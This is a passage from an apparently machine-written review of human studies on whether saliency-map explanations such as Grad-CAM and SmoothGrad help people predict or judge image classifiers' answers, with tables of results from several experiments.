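Removing the maps in step 2 matters because a map could reveal the answer without teaching anyone the rule behind it. In the husky and fox tasks, the network was wrong on half the pictures, so a participant who just named the right animal would score about 50%. *VisionLogic* (2025) later used a similar design, with explanations during training but not testing.

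The usefulness score after $K$ training pictures compares people who trained with maps to people who trained without them:

$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{P(\text{person predicts the network's answer}\mid\text{maps})}{P(\text{person predicts the network's answer}\mid\text{no maps})}$$

The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, with the overall usefulness score in brackets. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

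| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Input gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient times image | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
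| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, and the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped significantly with the foxes. Each condition had about 30 people giving 21 answers each, so the difference between two conditions would vary by about 3 points by chance alone. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit for the foxes, though it would not have missed one close to the 21 points that Grad-CAM added for the huskies.

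The best method also changed with the task. Colin and colleagues suggest that speckled gradient maps work well for fine details such as leaf veins but break up large areas such as snow, while Grad-CAM and occlusion maps are too coarse to show veins.

An earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), had a similar result. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images.

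### Where the network looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues attribute the fox result to maps showing where the evidence is but not what it is. When a map highlights the ears on both foxes, people can't tell whether the network uses their size, shape or colour. To test this explanation, they cut out the highlighted patches for both classes in each task and measured how similar they were, using a score designed to match human judgments. For Grad-CAM, similarity was 0.24 for the husky task, 0.31 for the leaves and 0.38 for the foxes. Across all methods and tasks, maps tended to be less useful when the patches looked more alike.

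This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The patches that Integrated Gradients highlighted on the leaves had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any for the foxes, yet those maps still helped. The tasks also differ in other ways. Colin and colleagues picked the foxes because the network kept confusing them, so the network may have had no simple rule for people to learn, however good the maps were.

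If the explanation is right, maps should be least useful on fine-grained datasets, where the highlighted parts often look alike. A contrastive map could narrow the region to the beak, but a birdwatcher would still have to guess what about the beak mattered. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis (2024), concludes that maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel pursues two remedies. One is to train networks to rely on the features people use, and the other is to explain decisions through concepts, which are meant to show what the network detects as well as where.

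### Do more accurate maps help more?

Deletion scores predicted usefulness poorly in Colin and colleagues' experiments. On the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores, and insertion scores did no better. This comparison covers only six methods and two tasks where maps helped. Deletion also tends to favour scattered gradient maps, which people may find hard to read, so the result may reflect that bias more than the value of faithful maps.

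Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the effect of map accuracy directly by inventing an AI whose correct map they knew. They showed 200 people line graphs that rose and fell at random. Each graph had either an added peak, which made it class A, or an added valley, which made it class B. For one group, the heatmap marked the added feature. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only part of it overlapped the feature. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more with heatmaps but no feedback.

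| Overlap with the true feature | Correct predictions | People who could describe the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People did clearly worse with the two least accurate maps than with the perfect one, but the difference between the 85% and 100% accurate maps could be due to chance. Map accuracy therefore matters, but many people stayed near chance even with perfect maps. Those maps showed where the feature was but not that its peaks and valleys mattered, much as a red patch on a fox's ear shows the location but not what about the ear matters.

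People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their success only when the maps were perfect, so they could not always tell whether a map was helping them. Baer and colleagues chose line graphs so that nobody could use knowledge of familiar objects. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with photographs of birds.

### Deciding whether to believe an answer

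*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied a more common use of maps, deciding whether a particular answer is right. It ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a photograph and the explanation for the network's prediction, but not the class name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are networks designed to produce explanations for their own predictions.

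| Explanation | Dataset | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | CUB | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | CUB | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | CUB | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | CUB | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Suppose a bird classifier is right 80% of the time. If people believed its predictions at the rates found for Grad-CAM on CUB, 81% of the predictions they believed would be right, so their judgment would add almost nothing.

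Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People believed most wrong predictions while looking at explanations, but without that comparison the study can't show that the explanations caused the belief. A map's overlap with the object had almost no correlation with people's confidence, so good localization alone doesn't seem to have convinced them.

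In another task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked which species the network had chosen, they succeeded 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. So the maps gave people some information about the network's choice, but did not help them find the true species when that choice was wrong. On ImageNet, people identified the network's choice less often, 48.0% of the time when it was right and 35.6% when it was wrong.

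*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the prototypes' activation values and asked for overly fine ratings of vague qualities. These choices may have put ProtoPNet and ProtoTree at a disadvantage, but they matter less for Grad-CAM. *HIVE*'s participants valued explanations despite their results. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

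### Persuasion and information measured together

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a group without explanations. They asked 320 people to accept or reject the answers of a ResNet-34 on ImageNet and Stanford Dogs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map;
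- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for small areas that give the class a high score;
- a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier;
- the three most similar training pictures of the predicted class.

The table covers unaltered photographs, chosen so that half the network's answers were wrong and its confidence was often misleading. A wider gap between the two acceptance rates means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

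| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet: right / wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | Dogs: right / wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% / 39.2% | 46 | 75.1% / 58.3% | 17 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% / 40.6% | 49 | 77.9% / 60.5% | 17 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% / 39.7% | 47 | 79.0% / 67.5% | 12 |
| Eye-catching object | 83.8% / 39.6% | 44 | 71.2% / 53.8% | 17 |
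| Similar pictures | 89.3% / 36.7% | 53 | 79.6% / 67.0% | 13 |

On the dog photographs, Grad-CAM made people slightly more likely to accept the network's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gap between the two acceptance rates stayed the same. Extremal Perturbation narrowed that gap, raising acceptance by 4 points for right answers and 9 points for wrong ones. In the full experiment, which also included images altered to fool the network, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar pictures of dogs did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation.

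Saliency maps seem more helpful on an ordinary mix of ImageNet photographs, where most of the classifier's answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that people would judge 84.8% of answers correctly with only the label and confidence, and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. Much of this gain could come from heatmaps making people more willing to accept the classifier's answers. On easy photographs, Grad-CAM raised the share of right answers that people accepted from 92% to 98%, while the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 79% to 78%. Even the heatmap made without using the classifier raised the estimated overall accuracy.

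On an ordinary mix of dog photographs, a simple rule that accepted any answer with at least 50% confidence was right 81.1% of the time. Every group with heatmaps did worse than this, while people who saw similar pictures reached 82.9%. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, also found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps. These photograph studies used older convolutional networks, and maps of newer networks may be easier or harder to learn from.

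### When maps did expose a fault

Saliency maps helped people in the husky task. Participants who trained with Grad-CAM predicted the network's answers far better than those who trained without maps, even though nobody told them about the background. But they were already looking for a fault, because the study taught them how to infer a rule from maps and told them that the AI made mistakes. The AI also had only two possible answers, and the background was a large cue that was easy to name. When Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues only asked people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, SmoothGrad maps did not lead the people to reject the network that relied on a shortcut.

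The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates the easiest case by adding a small white square to the top left corner of every training picture of a car, but not to the pictures of cats. On new pictures with the square, the gradient map peaked inside it 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100% of the time. However, the exercise checks only that corner, and the textbook warns that such maps reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check".

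People do much worse when only the researchers know the answer. For *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

In medicine, clinicians reading a saliency map must decide about one patient without knowing whether the model is wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. In its own tests, maps changed between hospitals but did not identify the classifier's errors. For the convolutional network, the relation between how plausible a map looked and whether the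 answer was correct reversed from one hospital to another, so a radiologist who had learned to trust sensible-looking maps at one hospital could be misled by them at the next.
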